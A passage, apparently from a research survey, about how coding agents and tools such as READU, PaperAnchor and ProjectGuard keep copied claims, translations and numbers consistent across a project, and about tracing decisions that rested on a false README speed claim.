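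The best direct evidence on copies comes from only the two replayed runs in which the pre-commit check got the agent to fix every skill count. READU found 24 errors in which related documents, translations, links or names no longer agreed. In one of them, the Italian translation of a Linux guide still required an older version of the Rust language after the English page had changed. But READU doesn't report how often a correction reached every affected place.

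PaperAnchor avoids copying some numbers by inserting them from recipes, so rerunning an experiment can update every place that uses the same recipe. Rerunning it wouldn't change a phrase like "nearly twice as fast", which contains no number to replace. A separate record of the project's state, as in ProjectGuard, might help an agent find such phrases if someone had recorded their connection to the result.

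None of these studies measured whether an agent could find and reverse a decision that depended on a false claim. Git would still contain the deleted code that split the weather-converter job between two machines, so restoring it could be easy. It would be harder to know that the code was deleted because of the speed claim. A maintainer could find the decision from a commit message like "remove job splitting because the README gives a 1.8 times speed-up", but not from "simplify nightly job".
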